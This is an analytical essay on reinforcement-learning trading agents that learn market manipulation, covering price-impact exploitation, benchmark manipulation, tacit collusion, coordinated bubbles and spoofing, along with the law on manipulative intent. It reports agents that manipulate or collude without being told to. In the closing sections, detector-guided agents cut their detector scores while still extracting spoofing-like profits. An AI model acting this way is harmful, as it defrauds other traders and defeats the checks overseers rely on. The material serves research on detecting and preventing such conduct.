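If s is the standard deviation of the result of one round trip and μ is the true average gain, the average of n round trips has a standard error of s/√n. For a gain of μ to reach significance at the 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which requires:

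n ≈ (1.96 · s / μ)²

For the two-speed plan at σ = 0.003, s is 0.0257 and n is about 2,300. At σ = 0.0168, s is 0.1442 and n is about 74,000. The 1,000 test runs were too few in both cases. Even n runs would give only about a 50% chance of a significant result, because the measured average is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. An 80% chance would take about twice as many runs.

DDPG's profit is easier to detect because its trades are smaller. With an average gain of 0.0005, detecting that profit takes about 900 round trips at σ = 0.003 and about 29,000 at σ = 0.0168.

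These numbers would be hard to reach in a real market. Tsaknaki and colleagues assume that a large order takes 0.39 of a trading day on average. If each round trip took that long, 2,300 of them in succession would take about three and a half years, and 74,000 would take more than a century.

However, the highest volatility may be less realistic than it looks. The researchers derived 0.0168 by scaling Microsoft's daily volatility to the duration of an average large order, but the model adds noise of this size at each of the 21 steps. Each step would need a volatility of only about 0.0037, close to the middle setting, to give the whole round trip a volatility of 0.0168. The two-speed plan would then need about 3,500 round trips.

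Noise can also mislead a learner. Over 500 round trips at σ = 0.0168, the two-speed plan's average result has a standard error of about 0.0064, six times its true gain, so a learner that judged the plan by this average could easily reject it. The large losses of SLSQP with estimated parameters show how costly such errors can be.

It is less clear that noise stopped DDPG from learning. The standard deviation of its results is about 2.6 times σ in all three columns, which suggests it held similar amounts at every volatility. If its policy was also similar, its true gain at σ = 0.0168 was about the same as at the other two volatilities, and the test had too few runs to detect it.

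An auditor who looked only at profits would face the same problem. At the highest volatility, 1,000 round trips without a significant profit would be weak evidence that an agent was not manipulating the price. In a simulator, the auditor could measure the agent's impact directly by replaying the same random noise with and without the agent's trades and comparing the two price paths. This is not possible on a real exchange, but an auditor there could still look at the orders, since 20 small purchases followed by one large sale are visible in a single round trip whether or not it made money.

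### How much the agent discovered

DDPG's final policy was to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last one. This resembles the two-speed plan, but the design of the experiment may account for much of it. The paper gives the reward at each step as:

r_t = S_t v_t − κv_t²

Since v is positive for a purchase, the first term adds the value of the shares the agent buys to the reward, although buying them costs money. At any positive price, the immediate reward is highest when the agent buys S_t/2κ shares. This reward favours buying even when the agent's trades have no permanent impact.

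Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of trading follows from this formula. When they put a minus sign in front of the first term, so that sales earned money and purchases cost money, the agent learned to sell during the first 20 steps. Its choice of direction is therefore not evidence that it had learned to exploit its market impact. The change does not show that the original strategy was unprofitable, because selling slowly and then buying back quickly is just as profitable in this model.

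The final sale is not good evidence either. The agent has to end with no shares, so if it buys for 20 steps, it must sell everything at the last step. Any policy that kept buying until the deadline would produce the same slow buying and fast selling.

The size of the trades is better evidence of learning. A plan that buys steadily for 20 steps and sells at the last one is profitable only if it buys less than about 0.14 shares per step, while the agent was free to trade up to 15. The most profitable speed is about 0.07 shares per step. Its expected gain is about 0.0005, which matches DDPG's average at the two lower volatilities. The agent therefore ended up with a profitable policy, although it is hard to tell why from the published reward.

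The test would be clearer if the reward were the actual cash gained or lost over the whole round trip, and if the researchers trained a second agent in a market with linear impact, which would offer no opportunity for manipulation. If the second agent also bought for 20 steps and then sold, the pattern could not be a response to such an opportunity.

### A market built to be exploitable

The experiment also depends on unusually nonlinear permanent impact. In *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact*, Almgren, Thum and colleagues (2005) analysed 29,509 large orders in US stocks that Citigroup's trading desks executed between December 2001 and June 2003. They estimated the exponent for permanent impact at 0.891, with a standard error of 0.10, and could not reject a value of 1. Tsaknaki and colleagues based their model's ratios of volatility to impact on this study but chose an exponent of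 0.1.

With an exponent of 0.891 and the same θ and κ, the best buying speed in the two-speed plan falls below a millionth of a share per step, and the gain is practically zero. The profit in the experiment therefore depends heavily on using an exponent far from the measured one. This calculation is very sensitive to the ratio of θ to κ, however, so it does not prove that real markets are safe.

Other studies find that impact is clearly nonlinear, often growing with the square root of the volume traded, but this does not necessarily allow manipulation. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (Guéant, 2013) describes a model in which each extra share moves the price less as the trader's total purchases grow. Buying four shares might raise the price twice as much as buying one, and selling all four then brings the price back to where it started. The speed of trading changes neither effect,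 so the trader gains nothing by buying slowly and selling fast.

Impact may also fade. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) used data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange and found that the impact of a single order grows with the square root of its volume and then decays. If much of the price rise from slow buying disappears before the agent sells, the agent loses much of the profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues list such temporary effects as a subject for future work.

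Evidence from other simulated markets has similar limits. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* describes an agent that began manipulating its market without a bonus for doing so. In each cycle, the agent bought for about 26 days and sold over about 130. This is the reverse of slow buying and fast selling, so nonlinear impact alone cannot explain its profit. The market's rules also made wash trades push the price up directly. When the researchers removed that effect without retraining the agent, its average return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%. They based their conclusion that linear impact eliminates the cycles on simplified equations, and did not train an agent in a linear market to test it.

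An earlier paper, *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020), reported that a genetic algorithm found manipulation without being given any trading strategy to start from. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best candidates so far. Here, each candidate was a list of 800 decisions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The algorithm ran 15 million simulations of a market with 900 other traders, whose rules gave a lot of weight to recent price trends. Under the winning list, the agent bought heavily at the start, which pushed the price up, and then sold to the trend followers after they had driven it higher.

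Every simulation used the same random numbers, so the algorithm found the best list of trades for one sequence of events. It did not learn a policy that could respond to a new market, and Mizuta notes that testing the result on new data was impossible. The study shows that a search for profitable trades can find manipulation, but not how easily a trading agent would learn to manipulate prices.

Mizuta also ran the search as a backtest, in which the algorithm traded against a fixed record of prices that its orders could not change. In the backtest, the algorithm bought because the price was below the asset's fundamental value, and it found no manipulation. Developers often train and test trading agents on past prices like this. Such an agent does not get the feedback it needs to learn this kind of manipulation, but it would if it continued to learn on a live exchange.

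## Manipulation made of real trades, and the law's test of intent

The agents in the previous section could profit only from the price they moved. A trader can also lose money on its trades but profit overall, if the price it moves determines its payout from another contract. Each of its orders may be a real offer that it would honour, so a regulator has little basis for objecting except the reason for placing them, and there may be no human reason if a learned policy chose the orders.

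### A trader with a stake in the benchmark

A benchmark is a published number, usually a price or an interest rate, used to calculate what the parties to a contract owe each other. Banks reported the figures used to set LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, while holding contracts that depended on it, and several parties were convicted of manipulating it. Regulators then pushed for benchmarks based on actual transactions. These are harder to falsify, but a trader can still move them by trading.

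Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman of the University of Michigan simulated this in a limit order book for one security in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (2019). Ten background traders and one manipulator each arrive at random, about 50 times on average over 10,000 time steps. On arrival, a trader cancels any unfilled order and places a new one for a single unit. The security's underlying value fluctuates around 100,000, and no trader can own or owe more than ten units. The benchmark is the session's volume-weighted average price, which equals the average transaction price because every trade is for one unit.

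The manipulator's payoff is:

V = V_market + ψβ

V_market is the agent's gain from trading, β is the benchmark, and ψ is the agent's holding in contracts tied to the benchmark, either 40 or −40. With a holding of 40, each point on the benchmark is worth 40 to the agent.

Suppose a session has 25 trades and the manipulator overpays by 2,500 in one of them. The average price rises by 100 and the contracts gain 4,000, for a net profit of 1,500. If the contracts gain ψ for each unit rise in the average price, overpaying by x in one of N trades costs x and brings in ψx/N, so it is profitable when ψ is greater than N. This calculation leaves out any effect on other people's trades, but it shows that the danger lies in large contracts that depend on a market with little trading.

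In the 2019 version, the manipulator follows a script. Background traders bid up to 1,000 below their own valuation when buying and ask up to 1,000 above it when selling. The manipulator does the same, then shifts every price by a fixed amount (0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000) in the direction that helps its contracts. Shearer and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which no trader could do better by switching to another available strategy, and ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they sampled. The manipulator chose a shift of 2,500 in every market setting they explored, so it bid 1,500 to 2,500 above its own valuation of a unit.

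The baseline for these results is the same markets without manipulation. The last row of the table describes a party outside the simulation, on the assumption that the manipulator's gain on the contracts is someone else's loss.

| | Gain from trading | Gain from the benchmark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator | Falls | Rises by more | Rises |
| Background traders | Rises | None | Rises |
| All traders together | Falls | Rises | Rises |
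| Other side of the contracts | None | Falls | Falls |

The background traders do well because the manipulator overpays them, so they have no reason to avoid it or complain. The people it harms may not be in the market.

Shearer and colleagues acknowledged that a script that ignores market conditions may not be the most effective way to manipulate a market. A later version, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), added strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to choose actions. The background traders kept their simple rules. The manipulator again lost on its trades and gained significantly more on the benchmark.

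Manipulation loses money in the market itself, so an agent rewarded only for its trading profit has no incentive to manipulate. The incentive comes from the term ψβ, which a firm could introduce innocently by rewarding an agent for the whole firm's profit when another desk holds the contracts. The firm can remove the incentive by leaving those contracts out of the reward, as long as it does not then use total profit to decide which trained agent to keep. But the agent can then no longer learn to hedge the contracts, which is a legitimate reason to trade.

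### Why the law looks for a purpose

Buying at a high price is not deceptive in itself, unlike placing a sham order, which the trader does not want to fill. In Markowski v. SEC (2001), a US federal appeals court considered the case of brokers who had supported a stock's price by bidding high and buying unwanted shares. The brokers argued that real bids and real trades could not be manipulation. The court accepted the SEC's view that a trade can be illegal solely because of the trader's purpose.

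That reasoning helps a prosecutor when a person chose the trades. But if purpose alone separates a manipulative purchase from a lawful one, a purchase made without a purpose seems to be lawful. *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) argues that opaque learning systems can undermine market-abuse law in this way, because the law relies on traditional tests such as intent and causation. In such a case, the developer asked for profit, the agent found a strategy that nobody had planned, and a court cannot punish the agent because it is not a person.

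Manipulation by an AI agent is also hard to prove, because US regulators often build their cases on emails and telephone calls between traders, and a neural network leaves neither. Even a clear wish to influence a price may not be enough to establish manipulation. In CFTC v. Wilson (2018), the trading firm DRW had bid for an interest-rate futures contract during the window in which the exchange set its daily settlement price, and DRW already held a position that gained when that price rose. A federal court ruled for DRW because the CFTC had not shown that the resulting prices were artificial. DRW believed that the contract was worth more than its market price and was willing to trade at its bids.

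The weakest step in the argument is the claim that nobody planned the conduct. Developers write the reward, choose the simulator, read the test results and decide to deploy the agent. If they put a benchmark contract in the reward and saw the agent pay too much for the underlying security, the development records are better evidence of what they knew than most traders' emails would be. The argument is much stronger when the developers had no such warning.

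### Rules that require less than intent

US and EU law contain several provisions that could apply to learned manipulation, and they differ mainly in the state of mind they require.

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that moves a security's price or creates active trading | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b), and SEC Rule 10b-5 | Manipulative or deceptive devices | Intent; federal appeals courts generally accept recklessness |
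| Commodity Exchange Act, section 6(c)(3) | Manipulating the price of a commodity, future or swap | Specific intent |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 6(c)(1), and CFTC Rule 180.1 | Manipulative or deceptive devices | Intent or recklessness |
| Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a)(5)(B) | Disregard for orderly trading in the closing period | Intent or recklessness |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12(1)(a) | Orders or trades likely to secure an abnormal or artificial price | None stated |
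| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12(1)(d) | Behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark | None stated, except for false inputs |

Section 9(a)(2) fits the Michigan case poorly even with a human manipulator, because that person would want a higher average price and would not care whether anyone else bought. The closing-period rule would not cover the case either, because the benchmark in the case averages prices over the whole session.

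Recklessness is more promising. The CFTC's rule defines it as departing so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. A firm that kept an agent running after its own tests showed the benchmark drifting towards the firm's contracts could meet that definition. A firm surprised by the first incident probably would not, although it is harder to claim surprise now that researchers have published the strategy.

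A negligence standard would cover more firms, since a court would ask only whether the developer had taken reasonable care, but the US Supreme Court ruled in Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder (1976) that negligence is not enough under section 10(b). Failure-to-supervise rules partly fill this gap by punishing poor oversight in itself, whatever anyone meant the software to do, as in CME Group's case against Budo over repeated self-trades. But the CFTC's general supervision rule applies only to firms and people registered with it, and a firm that trades only its own money may not have to register.

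Lawmakers could also hold a firm liable simply for deploying the system. The Commodity Exchange Act already makes a principal responsible for violations by an "official, agent, or other person" acting for it within the scope of that role, but a computer program is not obviously a "person" in this sense. Strict liability, which requires no fault, would avoid this problem. In the example with 25 trades, a firm that had to give back the 4,000 it gained on its contracts would be left with a trading loss of 2,500. If the chance of being caught were below 37.5%, however, manipulation would still be profitable on average, and the penalty would have to exceed the 4,000 gain to deter it.

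The EU comes closest to a test based on effects. Article 12's benchmark provision bans supplying false or misleading inputs if the person "knew or ought to have known" that they were false, but its ban on any other behaviour that manipulates the benchmark's calculation mentions no state of mind. An agent that bought at inflated prices could fall under that second ban whatever its developer expected. Authorities must still consider the offender's degree of responsibility when they set an administrative penalty, and a separate directive only requires member states to make manipulation a crime when it is serious and intentional. For companies, Article 12 also applies to people who "participate in the decision" to trade, which is hard to apply when a policy makes each decision by itself.

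A test of effects is easier to apply to software than a test of intent, but harder to apply fairly. According to Cornerstone Research's *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims*, hedging, index rebalancing and the duty to get clients a good price often produce the same trading patterns around a benchmark as manipulation does. An index fund, for example, may have to buy heavily just before the close and will push the price up. If effects alone were enough, the fund would be guilty, which is why the EU rule on artificial prices allows a defence of legitimate reasons. That defence makes purpose relevant again and requires the firm to explain its trades, which will be difficult if it doesn't know why its agent made them.

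### Traders that collude without communicating

In the cases so far, one firm controlled the agent that moved the price. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology studied several learning agents trading in the same market. Their 2025 paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, reports that the agents earned more than competition would allow "without agreement, communication, or intent".

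Their market has traders who place random orders, a market maker who sets prices, and long-term investors who do not react to information. Q-learning programs act as the speculators, who receive information about the asset's value and play the same trading game repeatedly.

A simplified example with invented figures shows what they could gain. Two speculators, A and B, know that an asset is worth $24 more than its price. Each lot they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

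| Lots A buys | Lots B buys | Rise in price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | $16 | $64 | $64 |
| 6 | 6 | $12 | $72 | $72 |
| 9 | 6 | $15 | $81 | $54 |

Eight lots each is the competitive outcome, because neither speculator can do better by changing only its own order. In a cartel, each would buy six. Either member could then earn $9 more by buying nine, so holding back is worthwhile only if cheating leads to later losses. If both respond to cheating by returning to eight lots for a while, the cheat loses $8 in each of those rounds. With a discount factor of 0.95, two such rounds cost the cheat about $14.80 in present value, which is enough to deter cheating.

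A and B cannot see each other's orders, but they can see the price. A rise of about $12 suggests that both held back, and a rise of about $15 suggests that at least one did not. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that when random trading is light, the programs learn to trade cautiously as long as the price stays within a threshold, and aggressively once it moves beyond it. The researchers call this a price-trigger strategy.

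Random trading makes the signal less reliable. Suppose the threshold is a price rise of $13.50. If random orders move the price with a standard deviation of $0.50, the price almost never crosses the threshold by accident. With a standard deviation of $10, it crosses about 44% of the time when both traders hold back and 56% of the time when one cheats, so the signal is nearly useless.

Collusion disappeared in the middle range of noise, but when noise was high the programs again earned more than the competitive profit. The cause was a bias in learning that Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". In the example, if random orders add $20 to the price, a speculator who bought nine lots while the other bought six loses $99, but would have lost only $48 if it had also bought six. The bad result lowers the Q-value of the larger order, and the program may stop choosing it. An estimate that is too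 high gets corrected because the program keeps choosing that order, but one that is too low can last indefinitely because programs explore less as training goes on. Large orders have the most variable results, so they are the most likely to be dropped after bad luck.

The two mechanisms affect the market in similar ways. In the example, the price reflects two-thirds of the speculators' information when they compete and only half when they hold back. Goldstein reports that the market also becomes less liquid, so it is harder to trade without moving the price.

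It is less clear that both should be called coordination. With a price trigger, each program trades cautiously because of how the other would respond to aggressive trading. A researcher can test this by forcing one program to place a large order and watching how the other responds. With the learning bias, there is no such response. Each program has learned to trade too cautiously, and the extra profit is a side effect. Calling both collusion makes sense if the word means profits above the competitive level, but only the price trigger involves anything like a threat.

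Competition law would be hard to apply to either. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty requires an agreement or concerted practice between firms, or a decision by an association of firms. Firms generally break neither law if they watch the same prices and adapt to each other independently. Goldstein argues that regulators insisted on evidence of communication or intent because people find it hard to collude without talking, and that this may not be true of algorithms.

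### Agents that build a bubble together

Trading less than a competitor would is a mild offence, if it is one. A follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), looks at something closer to a classic pump-and-dump. Knowledge at Wharton publicised it in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). The study describes a market with positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall; arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited capacity; and a small number of informed speculators.

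Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $104. Two speculators buy ten lots each at an average of $103. Their buying takes the price past $104, trend-followers push it to $110, and the speculators sell to them at an average of $107. Each speculator earns $40, and the trend-followers hold an asset worth less than they paid.

Dou identifies two obstacles to this plan. The first is that once the price reaches $110, each speculator wants to sell before the other. If one sells at an average of $109 and the other then gets only $105, their profits are $60 and $20. The second is that a speculator who declines to join in the buying is hard to punish if no large bubble forms, so the threat of punishment that supports ordinary collusion is weak.

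The Q-learning programs in the earlier study did not have to overcome either problem. Goldstein calls them "reactive", meaning that they learned from the results of past actions. The new study used programs with an explicit planning module, which predicts how present trades will affect later market conditions. When trend-following was strong, these programs learned to create bubbles and sell out of them together, using linked price triggers. Goldstein's chart of a typical path shows them amplifying a genuine rise in value and then winding down until the price returns to the asset's true value. The reactive programs behaved differently in the same setting.

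Mizuta's genetic algorithm also made money from trend-followers, but it was a single trader replaying one fixed sequence of events, while here several programs had to time their trades around each other. The difference between the planning and reactive versions means that a firm cannot assume a clean test result for one learning method applies to another, even if the reward and the market stay the same.

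Dou describes the coordination as happening without communication or shared intent. There is certainly no shared intent in the sense of an agreement, but whether an individual planner has a purpose is more debatable. If its module forecasts that buying now will draw in trend-followers and that selling to them later will be profitable, and it buys because of that forecast, this is close to the purpose of inducing others to trade that section 9(a)(2) describes. If the developer logged the forecasts, the logs might give a regulator better evidence of purpose than a human trader would have left.

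### What a check on one agent's orders misses

A pre-trade check uses an agent's proposed order and whatever the firm knows about the market. In the example with A and B, suppose A proposes an order for six lots. If B is buying 12, six lots is A's best competitive response, because B's purchases leave only $12 of the mispricing. If B is also buying six, the same order is A's half of a cartel's trade. The two cases differ only in B's order, which A's firm cannot see, and in how each agent would react if the other changed its behaviour.

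Adding a cost to the agent's training does not help if the cost depends only on that agent's state and action. A constrained Markov decision process with such a cost would give both six-lot orders the same score. The developer could forbid small orders, but a rule that forced an agent to trade more aggressively would be strange and sometimes harmful. A limit on holdings would reduce any one agent's contribution to a bubble, but ten agents that each stayed under it could still create one together. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) notes more generally that groups of AI systems can produce bad collective outcomes even if each is "well-behaved" on its own.

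A firm can learn more by testing the policy than by checking its orders. It could train several copies in a simulator, force one to trade aggressively, and see whether the others punish it. This would expose a price trigger among the copies, but not one that the agent later develops with other firms' programs. An exchange or regulator can see orders from many firms and look for cautious trading that breaks down after sharp price moves, but, as with price impact, it cannot rerun a real market to test its suspicion.

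The benchmark manipulator escapes a single-market check for a simpler reason. It places orders in one market to profit from a position in another, possibly held at a different broker. A firm can fix this for its own positions by giving the checker a list of them, but no internal record would show what a rival's agent has learned.

### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein considers the simulations quite credible as evidence about real markets. People may behave differently in a laboratory because they know they are in one, but algorithms don't have this awareness. This addresses only part of the concern, because a learned policy depends on the market in which the algorithm learned it, and the same algorithm can learn a different policy in a real market.

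The simulated markets are unusually favourable to collusion. Yang (2025), discussing the collusion study, notes that the programs play an infinitely repeated game and that the results describe them after their behaviour has stabilised. On a real exchange, rivals arrive, leave and retrain, and the profits from holding back attract new traders who have not learned to do the same. A price trigger deters cheating only if the same opponents are still there to punish the cheat and the cheat can learn what caused the punishment. Nobody has shown that independently built agents would learn to collude in this way before the market around them changed.

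More realistic simulations give mixed evidence. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) put deep reinforcement learning agents in a market calibrated to realistic return predictability, where the agents' own trades affected prices. The agents behaved qualitatively like a fully informed rational trader, but could fall short of one quantitatively. A price trigger needs a fairly accurate threshold, so approximate learning might not be enough to sustain one. The learning bias depends on agents learning badly, so better evidence of their mistakes would not rule it out.

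The benchmark result depends less on long repetition, because a single manipulator needs no cooperation from its rivals. Its weak point is the small scale of the simulated market, which has 11 traders. The manipulator's 40 contracts are four times the most that any of them can hold in the security. By the ψ > N rule, 40 contracts would be far too few in a market with thousands of trades a day, although real traders may hold much larger positions. Many real benchmarks also use more complex calculations than an average price, which could make them easier or harder to move.

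Without waiting for a scandal, researchers can work out the conditions under which an agent would learn to manipulate, and then measure them. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) did this for spoofing and found that conditions on Nasdaq were conducive to an algorithm learning it. Regulators with data on positions could do a similar study of benchmarks by comparing the size of traders' contracts with the volume behind each benchmark. For collusion, researchers would need to know which traders use which learning algorithms, and Goldstein says no such data are available.

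## A trading agent that learned to spoof, and was trained not to

Spoofing requires only that other traders react to the order book, not a contract in another market or cooperation from rivals. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd gave a reinforcement learning agent ordinary trading actions and a reward for profit, and it learned to spoof without prompting. This appears to be the first demonstration of its kind. Byrd then tried to train the agent not to spoof, using a detector that scored its recent orders.

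Byrd's agent had to put spoofing together from steps that are each legal. Two earlier studies came close to this, but Martínez-Miranda and colleagues supplied the manipulative actions in advance, and Mizuta's genetic algorithm pushed up the price with real trades, which is not spoofing.

### The market and its victims

Byrd ran the experiments in ABIDES, an open-source simulator in which programs trade through a limit order book. The market has 500 traders that place orders at random around a private valuation, 500 that buy or sell when the price departs from their own valuation, and ten fast traders that predict short-term price moves from the order book. The fast traders are a spoofer's likely victims, because a sham bid changes the order book they use to make predictions.

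Byrd first wrote a spoofing script. While it holds stock, it keeps moving its sham bids so they stay close to the market without filling, and cancels them once it has sold. Over 960 simulated days with various settings, the script made money at the expense of the order-book traders. Their losses grew with the size of the sham bids, up to a limit. The other traders did slightly better than usual, presumably because the order-book traders could no longer exploit them.

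Spoofing works here because displayed orders move prices, by an amount that depends on who else is trading. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in ABIDES with a different mix of traders. Orders displayed one tick from the best price moved the midpoint by about a quarter of the spread within five seconds, and a display six times as large barely moved it further. At five ticks from the best price, the effect was about a third as large. Byrd, by contrast, found that the size of the sham bids mattered a great deal, while their distance made no difference within the range tested. The profits below are therefore specific to a market with ten traders who are easily fooled by displayed orders.

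### A detector that reads twenty messages

The detector, which Byrd calls Θ, reads 20 successive messages from one trader to the exchange and returns a score between 0 and 1. Byrd's simulations produced about 2.6 million such sequences, of which 84,666, or 3.2%, were spoofing. Byrd used 64% of the data to train the detector and kept the rest for validation and testing. A sequence counted as spoofing if the spoofing script had sent it, so a harmless stretch of the script's trading would have the same label as a sham bid.

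On data held back from training, the final version, a convolutional neural network, missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and raised 36 false alarms. But the task was easy enough that a network given only whether each message placed or cancelled an order missed just 18. The script evidently placed and cancelled orders in a pattern that no other program in the market shared.

The final detector uses only whether each message places or cancels an order and whether that order is to buy or sell. Adding price and quantity did not improve its accuracy, so Byrd left them out. As a result, the detector cannot distinguish a bid for ten shares from a bid for 2,500, or a bid at the front of the queue from one far below the market. It also analyzes one trader's messages at a time. If one agent placed the bids and another sold the stock, neither history would contain the whole pattern. *The Agentic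 Regulator* (2025), which Byrd co-wrote, proposes a second detector that would combine orders across a firm to catch this.

### What the agents learned

The learning agent's state consists of seven yes-or-no conditions:

- It holds stock.
- It bought that stock at a favourable price.
- Buying now would cost less than a reasonable price, judged from what it has observed.
- Selling now would beat its profit target.
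- Selling now would lose more than its permitted maximum.
- It has unfilled orders.
- The market has moved since it placed an unfilled order.

These allow at most 128 states. In each one, the agent chooses among six actions, so a complete table of Q-values has only 768 entries. The actions include placing a passive bid slightly below the market and cancelling the agent's open orders. Byrd fixed the size of the passive bid and its distance from the market, so the agent learned only when to place it.

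The agent chose actions by the Boltzmann rule, which turns Q-values into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(j))

The sum is over all available actions j. The agent is more likely to choose an action with a higher Q-value, but it sometimes tries the others. Each agent trained for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more, and Byrd repeated this ten times with different random numbers.

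| Agent | Mean daily profit | Mean detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest script | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learner that cannot cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 |
| Spoofing script, using the agent's actions | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Unconstrained learner | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Learner with action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 |
| Learner with reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 |

The learner that could not cancel orders could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. It lost money on 5% of days, so an agent could learn to trade honestly at a profit in this market. The learner with all six actions made about 150 times as much, and the detector scored its messages nearly as high as the spoofing script's.

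Byrd had first checked that a spoofing script could make money with the same states and actions, so the agent discovered spoofing within a small set of options known to include it. But nothing in the reward specifically favoured spoofing, and any developer who lets an agent place and cancel bids gives it much the same options.

It is unclear whether such an agent would break US law. Byrd notes that, according to CFTC guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing.

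### Shaping the reward

Byrd's first method changes what the agent earns in training. When the agent closes a profitable position, it receives:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

Here r is the actual profit and Θ is the detector's score for the agent's last 20 messages. Losses and message charges are unchanged. If the detector gives a score of 0.9 to a sale that made $1,000, the agent learns from a reward of only $100, which is less than it would get for an honest sale that made $150.

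A spoofed sale that made $2,000 would count as $200, so it would still look better than the honest one. Spoofing looks better whenever its profit is more than 1/(1 − Θ) times the honest profit. The unconstrained learner made about 119 times as much per day as the honest script. If the formula applied to whole days, spoofing would be the worse choice only if the detector's score were above 0.99. At the learner's average score of 0.755, its daily profit of $61,764 would count as about $15,100, still 29 times the honest profit. The real calculation is made for each sale, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how much the method relies on a detector that is almost certain.

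Another weakness is that the agent sells before it cancels its remaining sham bids, so the score for that sale can reflect only earlier cancellations, such as those it made to keep its bids near the market.

### Reranking the actions

The other method leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Before each step, the program adds each possible action to the recent history and asks the detector to score the result. The probability of an action becomes:

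P(a) ∝ exp(Q(a) × (1 − Θ(a)))

Suppose the agent can either place another bid, which has a Q-value of 3 and would produce a detector score of 0.9, or do nothing, which has a Q-value of 2 and a score of 0. Without guidance, the agent places the bid 73% of the time. Reranking lowers the exponent for the bid from 3 to 0.3, which reduces the probability of placing it to 15%.

The probability of the bid can't fall to zero. Even with a score of 1, the exponent is 0 and exp(0) is 1, so the bid still has a probability of 12%. An agent that faced this choice 20 times would have about a 92% chance of placing the bid at least once.

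If the Q-values are negative, the printed formula makes the flagged action more likely. Suppose the agent holds a losing position, the bid has a Q-value of −2 and doing nothing has a Q-value of −1. Multiplying −2 by 0.1 gives −0.2, which is now the higher of the two, so the probability of the flagged bid rises from 27% to 69%. Negative Q-values are quite possible here, because every message costs money and some positions lose. Spoofing was so profitable in Byrd's market that its Q-values were probably positive most of the time, which would explain why reranking still lowered the average score.

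A history that already looks like spoofing also causes a problem, because one more message may not change the score much. If all six actions scored 1, every exponent would be 0 and the agent would choose among them at random.

Byrd took reranking from *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021), which used it in text games with a classifier trained on a children's comic strip about good and bad behaviour. The formula in that paper has the same problem with signs. It multiplies the agent's raw score for an action by the classifier's rating of how acceptable the action is, and both numbers can be negative. An action with a raw score of −2 and a rating of −0.5 gets +1, even though both numbers count against it.

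Subtracting a penalty avoids this. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that lowers an action's Q-value by a fixed amount λ whenever a classifier flags the action. The table shows this method applied to the two examples above, with λ = 4.

| | No guidance | Multiply by 1 − Θ | Subtract 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values of 3 (flagged) and 2 | 73% | 15% | 5% |
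| Q-values of −2 (flagged) and −1 | 27% | 69% | 0.7% |

Mujtaba and colleagues prefer to leave the trained agent unchanged and blend its action probabilities with those of a classifier when it acts. This is convenient if the rules change often, because the agent doesn't need retraining. But with equal weights, a flagged action always keeps at least half its original probability, so the 73% in the example could not fall below about 37%. In their tests on ten text games, equal blending cut ethical violations by 38% and the agent's points by 47%. An agent trained with the subtracted penalty had 35% fewer violations and lost only 7% of its points. Blending with more weight on the classifier did better on some kinds of violation, such as killing, but lowered the agent's points further.

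### Whether the guided agents stopped spoofing

Byrd concludes that the guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof, but acknowledges that the study equates spoofing with a high detector score. By that measure, the guidance worked very well, with reranking cutting the average score by 94%, to 0.043.

The profits are harder to explain. Both guided agents earned about 40 times as much as the honest script. Byrd also reports average results for the other traders, which show who lost money. The next table adds up the losses of the ten order-book traders, assuming that Byrd's average for this group covers only the nine slower ones. Under that assumption, all gains and losses in the market sum to almost zero, as they should.

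| Agent | Mean daily profit | Combined daily loss of the ten order-book traders |
|---|---|---|
| Honest script | $517 | $12,900 |
| Learner with action reranking | $21,871 | $767,700 |
| Learner with reward shaping | $19,987 | $786,100 |
| Unconstrained learner, 750-share bids | $23,644 | $1,003,200 |
| Unconstrained learner, 1,500-share bids | $120,997 | $5,021,300 |
| Unconstrained learner, 2,500-share bids | $61,764 | $7,024,000 |

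Under reranking, the traders that spoofing harms lost about 60 times as much as under the honest script. Most of that money went to the thousand other traders, but the same groups won and lost as with spoofing.

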